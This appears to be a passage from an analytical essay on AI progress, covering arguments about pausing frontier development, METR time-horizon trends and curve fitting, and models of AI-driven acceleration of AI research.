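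All of this requires both sides to be afraid. A developer that puts x at only 0.5 expects 3.5 from continuing alone and 3 from a mutual pause, so it will break the agreement. Governments plainly do not share this fear yet. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Opinion inside the companies is more favourable, but Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that they keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

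### Two attempts at restraint in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments in gene splicing. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, and another would have joined bacterial DNA to DNA from tumour viruses. No treaty required anyone to comply and no inspectors checked, but Berg later recalled that scientists universally observed the moratorium. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments.

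A month later the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. It banned developing and stockpiling such weapons but also had no inspectors. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), describe how the Soviet Union, which had helped draft the treaty, secretly expanded its programme and continued it until about 1992. Part of the work used genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous.

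The two halts concerned related science and neither had inspectors, so they probably differed in outcome because the incentives differed. Biologists lost little by waiting seven months. They published openly and depended on public grants, so anyone who cheated would have had trouble using the results. The Soviet government expected a military advantage, could hide its laboratories, and had officials who believed the United States was cheating too.

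Frontier AI is more like the Soviet case, because developers work in secret and stand to gain a great deal from a lead. But the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when rules are ready, a useful feature it shares with Asilomar. The bill's permanent ban on superintelligence would have to last for decades, as the weapons convention was supposed to.

### What a halt would cost

Amodei, who wants slower progress, gives one of the strongest arguments against stopping. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If the cures he expects would prevent one death in ten, about 6 million more people would die if those cures came a year later. His forecast may be far too optimistic, and existing models could do a good deal of medical research during a pause.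 Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if capability stayed at its present level, and they mention that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks.

A halt would also give great power to whoever enforced it. The proposed department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would therefore need access to the most dangerous systems in the country. A government that exempted its own army or intelligence services could end up with the only advanced AI. Unrestricted development might concentrate power just as badly, as Hinton and his co-authors warn. A law could reduce the danger by binding the government too and giving courts and foreign inspectors a role, though each of these provisions would make the law harder to pass.

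Rivals outside the agreement could catch up. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while everyone else maintains theirs. The American companies would lose half a month of their lead each month, and all of it after a year. That year could still be useful, particularly if they used it to work on safety, but a longer slowdown would need other countries to join. Those countries may well suspect the leader's motives, because a freeze preserves the existing order. According to Alberto, China's *Global Times* called pacing an attempt to protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

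Even a worldwide agreement would become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. If computing costs fell fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use, a $1 billion training run would cost about $1 million five years into a ban. If the ban also stopped improvements in algorithms, and only hardware kept getting cheaper, by a factor of 1.5 a year, the same run would still cost about $130 million. At that cost, inspectors could concentrate on governments and large companies, but at $1 million they would also have to watch thousands of universities and small firms.

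## What the measured trends can and cannot show

How urgently governments need to decide on a halt depends partly on whether AI progress is about to slow down anyway. Past measurements can't settle that, because until quite late, a curve that will flatten looks almost the same as one that won't. They do show that capability has grown quickly, and on several measures faster since 2024.

### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

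Suppose the time horizon H follows a logistic curve, written here with its ceiling K and its midpoint t₀, the date at which H reaches half of K:

H = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Well before the midpoint, this is almost identical to the exponential K · e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the exponential by the logistic curve shows how far apart they are:

exponential ÷ logistic = 1 + e^(r(t − t₀))

A time constant, 1/r, is the time an exponential takes to grow about 2.7-fold. Three time constants before the midpoint, the exponential is only about 5% higher than the logistic curve (the ratio is 1 + e^(−3)). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR most recently estimated, one time constant is about 5.2 months.

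| Time constants before the midpoint | Months | Exponential is higher by | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6 | 5% | 21 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 14% | 8.4 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2 |

METR's longest time horizon for a public model was 27 hours in November 2026. A ceiling 21 times higher, at about 570 hours (14 working weeks), would so far have put the curve only about 5% below an exponential. Researchers also have to estimate that exponential from the same data, so the line they fit can be slightly less steep and hide part of the gap.

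The error bars are far wider than 5%. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A true horizon of 24 hours would also fall within that range, so one such measurement couldn't tell the curves apart even at the midpoint. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

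Growth rates are easier to measure than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR's strongest programmers attempted the hardest tasks, because they would have finished them unusually quickly and made the long horizons of recent models too low.

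The growth rate of a logistic curve is r · (1 − H/K), so the doubling time at the midpoint is twice what it was at the start, or 7.2 months in this example. This slowdown comes too late to be a useful warning, because the horizon has only one doubling left by then.

### A plateau forecast from February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that AI might already have passed the midpoint of a logistic curve, after which growth slows. METR had written that a logistic fit put the midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted their own logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 models that had advanced the frontier, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025.

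That date implies a ceiling of under five hours. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve can't have been much higher than that at its midpoint, and the ceiling is twice the midpoint value.

The curve fitted the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR had minimised the error in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss on a two-second horizon counts the same as a 10% miss on a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself, where the two-hour miss counts about 13 million times as much. Their fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models, and only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed midpoint. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR's exponential isn't fair.

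Their second model gives a reason why growth might stop. It separates what a base language model can do from what it gains through reasoning, meaning training that teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Base and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The fit put the midpoint for base ability at 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning began to drive growth just as base models were levelling off, so two successive S-curves looked like one exponential. Growth would then continue only with another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

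Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result about capability modelled as the product of several logistic curves whose midpoints are spread out in time. The intuition is that the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. With four equally steep curves, capability at first grows at four times the rate of a single curve. This falls to three times once one curve has levelled off, and the growth rate approaches zero after the last one has.

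METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 11 days after the date on the preprint. Even the bottom of its range, 5 hours, was above the ceiling that the simple S-curve implies, though the comparison isn't exact because METR used a newer set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly reached that ceiling, at about 4.9 hours according to the data in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.5 isn't among the 15 models, although METR had added it to its graph in December.

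The model with separate reasoning predicted similar horizons to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5, it would have been about 7 hours by that July, but Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached about 16 hours in May. Both forecasts were too low, and METR's measurements have shown no plateau since.

Ge and colleagues said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their ceiling was wrong, but the data would still be compatible with a higher one.

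### Evidence that progress sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later data. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. Predicting later data is a harder test than the one Ge and colleagues used, because a curve with many adjustable parameters can fit old data well and still predict badly.

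Epoch AI applied the test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves that bend upwards also did well, so the data show an acceleration but not its form.

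A single straight line fit the WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that test and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on training models for such conditions, which may explain the steady pace. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

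An acceleration doesn't fit the simplest version of Ge and colleagues' argument, since the growth rate of a product of logistic curves can only fall. Their version that treats reasoning separately allows acceleration, because reasoning adds almost nothing at first and then improves quickly. Under that version, a single new method could also speed up progress for a few years without changing where progress ends.

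Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon is growing at a pace of tenfold a year. At METR's original doubling time of about seven months, it would grow 3.3-fold. Some of the difference may come from changes in the tests. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though its estimate for the whole period barely changed.

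OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This is similar to Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If 5 points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the horizon doubles every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's.

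Such extrapolations have also been too low. On 14 January, a METR researcher made forecasts for 2026. The next month, the researcher wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) proposes Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust anyone's model of AI progress. Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more.

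The rule follows from one assumption, that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Let T be its total length. The fraction that has already passed, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). The probability of this is simply:

P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

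Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, so t is 7. The rule then gives the trend a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and an even chance of lasting another seven. Seven years is the median, though Alexander calls it the average. The mean is infinite, because the rule leaves a small chance of extremely long runs.

The estimate depends heavily on the start date. Counting from GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017, lowers the chance of an end within two years to 18%. Counting from the first reasoning model, in September 2024, raises it to nearly half. Alexander applies the rule to how long a trend goes on before it "changes shape", which includes speeding up. If Epoch AI is right, the trend that began in 2019 had already changed shape when he wrote. The 22% therefore includes the chance of faster growth as well as the chance of a plateau.

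The rule also fails when people know how the process works. A 90-year-old doesn't have an even chance of reaching 180, because we know how people age. Alexander agrees that someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it should forecast an epidemic from those facts. He thinks a good engineer could also have predicted that ramjets would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and a good economist that no country would pay for the next kind of engine.

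Nobody knows where AI improvement will stop, but limits on chips and money suggest that growth in computing power will slow from about 2028 or 2029. A forecast based only on Lindy's law, the rule that a trend can be expected to last about as long again as it already has, would leave out this evidence.

It is also doubtful that we are observing the trend at a random moment, since people usually start to discuss a trend once it has become impressive. Alexander supports his argument with cases in which forecasters predicted a levelling-off too early, such as the United Nations on falling birth rates and official projections of solar power. A list of trends that ended just when people had begun to rely on them would support the opposite conclusion.

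### Whether hours measure difficulty

The same progress can look like a plateau in one unit and exponential growth in another. Suppose a task has many steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result. The longest task it completes half the time then has about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. At 99% accuracy this is 69 steps, at 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.75% it is 277. Accuracy per step levels off while task length doubles each time. Sinha and others describe this effect in work that Ge and colleagues cite. Which measure matters more depends on the job. A company that wants long projects done without supervision cares about task length, but one that uses AI to answer single questions may hardly notice the last half percentage point of accuracy.

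Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* objects to using human time as the scale, because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Programmers took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes to write one piece of payment software in METR's collection, while models long had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", which takes a person a few seconds. The essay also praises METR's care in building its tasks. If different things are difficult for AI than for people, a time horizon measured on one collection of tasks may not carry over to another collection with the same human times.

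The choice of tasks also matters. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and criticises the small, biased sample of people who attempted them. METR acknowledges that its original tasks could all be scored automatically and involved no other agents. Few had limited resources or penalties for mistakes, whereas an engineer who accidentally deletes a customer's database can't just start again. These differences probably make the horizons too long as a guide to ordinary work, but they would change the growth rate only if progress were slower on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

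Tests also stop measuring progress once models approach the highest achievable score. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 the best models have all scored between 88% and 93%. Lee explains that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A logistic curve would fit these scores very well, but its ceiling would come from the errors in the exam.

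When models solve METR's hardest tasks, the upper bound of its estimate becomes very uncertain, as it did for Opus 4.6, but the estimate doesn't level off. METR can add longer tasks, but it pays people at least $50 an hour to attempt them. One attempt at a 160-hour task therefore costs $8,000 or more, and METR has to find someone who is free for a month.

Longer tasks are also harder to score. METR's November update included more work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. METR found progress on hard-to-score tasks too, so the results don't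 show that judgement has stopped improving. But a single time horizon would not show how far judgement lags behind coding.

### Charts compared with daily work

The most direct check on the charts is what AI does for the people who use it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

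In November, the writer Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared such figures with the charts. He puts the 80% horizon, the length of real task that AI completes 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. (The OpenAI figure allows for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible.) The horizons that forecasters infer from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario is off by a factor of more than 100. He says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the charts predicted.

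OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. If success falls with task length along a logistic curve like METR's, two points are enough to determine it. The calculation below assigns each task the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 hours for one range and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.0-fold |
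| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The last row matches Naam's figure, but the 50% horizon grew much faster, doubling about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing on many short ones. The fitted curve became about a third flatter, which supports Gary Marcus's complaint about reliability more than it supports a general slowdown.

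The result is fragile. If October's success rate on the shorter tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes instead of 16. A change in the mix of tasks could easily cause a difference of that size. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code to serve models to users. With equal numbers of each job, the overall rate would be 52%. With three monitoring jobs for every coding job, it would be about 66%, even though the agents would be no better at either.

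OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, ixbt reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Researchers may have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would raise its success rate, or they may have started handing over harder jobs of the same length, which would lower it.

Part of the gap is because METR compares AI with a newcomer to a project, whereas OpenAI's staff know the code and its history. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert might be up to ten times faster than a newcomer. At 50% reliability, that would explain most of the gap, since METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. At 80% reliability, the gap is a factor of 33, so even a tenfold speed difference would leave a factor of about three unexplained. METR also found earlier that agents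 do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, the delay would be about 18 months at METR's current pace. Naam's case for a much longer delay depends on the gap continuing to widen, and four months of data from one company, at one level of reliability, is weak evidence for that. He has a much stronger case against using the charts as a direct measure of what AI can do at work. If a manager read "27 hours" and handed an agent three days of work without checking it, the results would usually fall short of what the manager expected.

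### Planning for several paths

Since the data fit several futures, some forecasters describe more than one. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) sets out four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists and other forecasters how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress were, and how each would affect the economy. Asking both questions separates two disagreements that people often confuse. Two economists can expect the same wage growth, one because she doubts that AI will improve much and the other because he doubts that better AI would affect the economy much.

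To work out in advance when measurements could distinguish such paths, suppose the best public horizon starts at 27 hours and follows one of four paths. The doubling times are invented, except METR's 3.6 months.

| Path | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | none | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Slows | 8 months | 76 hours | 216 hours |
| Continues | 3.6 months | 272 hours | about 2,740 hours |
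| Accelerates | 2 months | about 1,730 hours | about 110,000 hours |

If we also assume that each new estimate is proportionally as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6, an estimate of 76 hours after a year would have a range from about 32 to 418 hours. That would rule out a stall or an acceleration, but it would not distinguish slower progress from the present trend. After two years, an estimate of 216 hours would have a range from 90 to about 1,190 hours, which would also rule out the present trend.

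METR would need suitable tasks to do this. If the present trend continues, by the end of 2028 those tasks would have to take a person more than a year of full-time work, and a single human attempt at $50 an hour would cost about $137,000. Records of real work, like OpenAI's, may be better evidence by then, particularly if companies publish how the mix of tasks changes.

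## Whether AI-run research fades, holds steady or accelerates

Even if forecasters can't tell from a curve of AI progress whether it will bend, they can study what drives that progress. One driver is AI itself, because better systems help researchers build still better ones. I. J. Good left open whether this help outweighs the growing difficulty of further improvements, and Cunningham and colleagues work out when it does.

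This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people mean different things by the term. According to a METR note by two of the researchers behind the paper, some apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, some only to fully autonomous research, and others only to growth faster than exponential. The paper instead examines self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up although the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. A company could automate all of its AI research without its progress speeding up in this way.

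### The loop and its three regimes

The loop starts with algorithmic efficiency, A. By one simple measure in the paper, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. With higher efficiency, the same chips can train a more capable model, which helps researchers find improvements that raise efficiency again.

Efficiency (A) also affects research directly. A high A makes the next improvement harder to find if researchers have already found the easy ones, and easier to find if earlier discoveries serve as tools for later ones.

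An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The total elasticity of the loop is

e = a + b · c

Here a is the direct effect of efficiency on the speed of discovery, b is the effect of AI capability on the speed of discovery, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. With people and computing power held fixed, efficiency then grows according to

dA/dt ∝ A^e

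Going from A to 2A takes twice as much improvement as the previous doubling, but discovery is 2^e times as fast, so each doubling takes 2/2^e, or 2^(1−e), times as long as the one before. Growth slows if e is below 1, is exponential if e is 1, and accelerates if e is above 1. In the table, the first doubling takes one year.

| e | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | First 10 doublings take | First 20 doublings take |
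|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 22.6 years | 75 years | 2,470 years |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 1.9 years | 14 years | 42 years |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 11 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

At e = 0.5, efficiency can grow without limit, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than half a working life, and most people would say that progress had settled. At e = 1.2, the doublings shorten so fast that infinitely many would fit into about 7.7 years, but something would run short long before that and bring e down. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI, slightly less than the gain that corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon.

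In this model, exponential growth is steady only if e equals exactly 1 and stays there. Even at 0.9, the first 20 doublings take twice as long as they do at 1. This counts against the view that AI will improve at a constant rate forever through its own efforts. The fairly steady growth of the past decade came instead from companies adding researchers and chips. When those inputs grow at a constant rate, efficiency settles into constant growth for any e below 1. Nate Jones's ever-expanding bubble could therefore keep a regular pace for as long as the inputs keep growing, but limits on chips and money may slow their growth from about 2028.

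Economists have found that the direct effect, a, is well below 1 in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software and AI algorithms also find this effect too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Whether AI research accelerates therefore depends on b and c, the part of the loop that runs through AI capability.

### The 15% threshold

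To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI labour and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition e > 1 then becomes

r · u · c > 1

The return to research, r, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The authors estimate it from history, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. The effect of efficiency on capability, c, is about 6.5 ECI points for each unit of ln A, which is the same slope as 15 points for a tenfold increase. The remaining term, u, is the proportional rise in research effort that one more ECI point brings. Acceleration sustains itself if

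u > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from one to the other raised its research effort by 15%. (These percentages are logarithmic, so 15% is nearer 17% in ordinary compounding.)

For the actual value, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one by METR found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. That gives

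u = ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

A rise of 9% per point is below the threshold. Reaching 15% over the same 16 points would have required research effort to grow nearly twelvefold. If doubling research effort doubles the speed of discovery, a 9% rise gives an e of about 0.56. At that value, each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last if staff and computing power stayed fixed.

### What the calibration assumes

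The note for METR calls the calibration "very loose". The return to research is based on a 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, and using other published estimates moves the threshold a long way. In the table, research effort always triples each year, and only the growth of efficiency varies.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | 42% |
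| 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold a year | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10-fold a year | 2.10 | 7% |

On the fastest estimate, the loop would be strong enough at 9%. But research effort may have grown more than threefold, which would raise that threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The paper leaves this growth out because nobody outside the company knows how large the share was at the start.

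As Cunningham and colleagues say, the fourfold uplift is probably too high. They also pair a survey about Mythos Preview with the ECI gain of a different model. More importantly, an engineer who works four times as fast does not produce four times as much research, because experiments still take computing power and time. In an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's share of the effect equals its share of the cost, fourfold labour raises research effort by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. This increase works out to 2.9% per point, less than a fifth of the threshold.

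Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reaches a similar figure by judgement. It estimates that a fourfold productivity uplift would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Under its strict definition, such an uplift is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings. The paper also expresses doubt that Anthropic had achieved this.

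Other evidence on uplift is no firmer. Anthropic found that its engineers were each merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions eight times the code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) said AI had made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who know how badly people have judged such gains in the past, reported the smallest increase in value of any group.

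These figures are all averages over a year or more, and the loop may be getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two models that could hardly help them. The value for the latest models could therefore be much higher than the averages of 9% or 2.9%.

### Bottlenecks

The loop weakens if AI multiplies one input to research while another stays scarce. Experiments are the most likely bottleneck. Suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally at the start, and AI then multiplies the labour while the compute stays fixed. The resulting increase in research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

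| | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Moderate substitutes (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| Good substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | none |

Researchers can save compute by choosing experiments well or running them on small models. But if the important results appear only in large runs, even a million brilliant AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

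In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can substitute for compute, using changes in the relative cost of the two at leading AI companies. Their answer depends on how they define an experiment. In their basic specification, labour and compute are good substitutes. When they account for frontier experiments having to grow along with the models, the two become strong complements, so more labour achieves little without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues judge the findings inconclusive. The compute bottleneck, one of the main arguments against an intelligence explosion, therefore remains neither proven nor refuted.

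People could also remain the bottleneck if AI lacks "research taste", the sense of which questions are worth pursuing. That gap appears to be narrowing. When Anthropic compared research decisions by its staff with decisions by its models, the 2025 models did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. But system cards from the same period show low success rates on complex debugging problems.

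Training data and computing power for final training runs could also run short. If the most valuable algorithms work only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests, automated researchers might discover methods that nobody has enough chips to use.

Money could loosen several of these constraints. Better models earn more revenue, which buys chips and data for the next ones. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to the one that runs through research. If the research loop's strength is 0.56, as the 9% figure implies, the economic loop has to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Through training compute alone, that would require budgets to grow by about 7% for each ECI point. AI companies' revenues have grown roughly threefold a year while the frontier gained about 14 points a year, which is nearly 8% per point. So the two loops together might already be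 just strong enough, under the optimistic assumptions that better models caused all of that revenue growth and that companies spent it on chips they could actually get. The economic loop is also slower, since power stations and chip factories take years to build, and it weakens as AI spending approaches the size of the economy.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI research could accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. If that process comes to need a hundredth of the computing power it did before, the total falls to 50.5% of the original amount, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further gains in that process then achieve almost nothing, although the early gains may have looked like the start of an explosion. Some improvements also have a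 natural limit. If the code that runs on a chip uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

A METR experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues showed such a pattern on a small scale. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. For people, each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in labour. Agents found their first gains much more cheaply, but almost stopped improving after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues compare them to an apple-picking machine that quickly strips the low branches but can't reach the high ones. The agents' results came from a single run, and a later model might get further, so the experiment is weaker evidence about where agents will stop improving than about how they fail.

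Acceleration could also last but stay narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, and computers can check much of that work automatically. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that raise economic output. Narrow capabilities could improve much faster while broad ones kept their old pace, particularly if the broad ones depend on data that is hard to collect. AI might then produce many mathematical proofs and new materials while making little difference to how a hospital schedules its staff. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is the more likely one in the near term.

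The gap that Naam found between benchmarks and office work supports the same conclusion. But the gap may not last, because a system built to do well on benchmarks might discover how to learn from a few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either discovery would quickly spread to other work.

A long, narrow acceleration would affect some people much more than others. An AI researcher's job could change beyond recognition within a year, while a company lawyer kept learning, at about today's pace, how each new model fails.

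### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of the loop's strength comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

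METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Some specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

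METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, better methods and data must account for all of the extra progress. With the earlier figures of 4.5-fold annual growth in compute and threefold annual improvement in algorithms, the contribution from algorithms must have grown about three times as fast as before for the total to grow 1.9 times as fast.

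METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considers the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. It had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and framing (METR, 2026).

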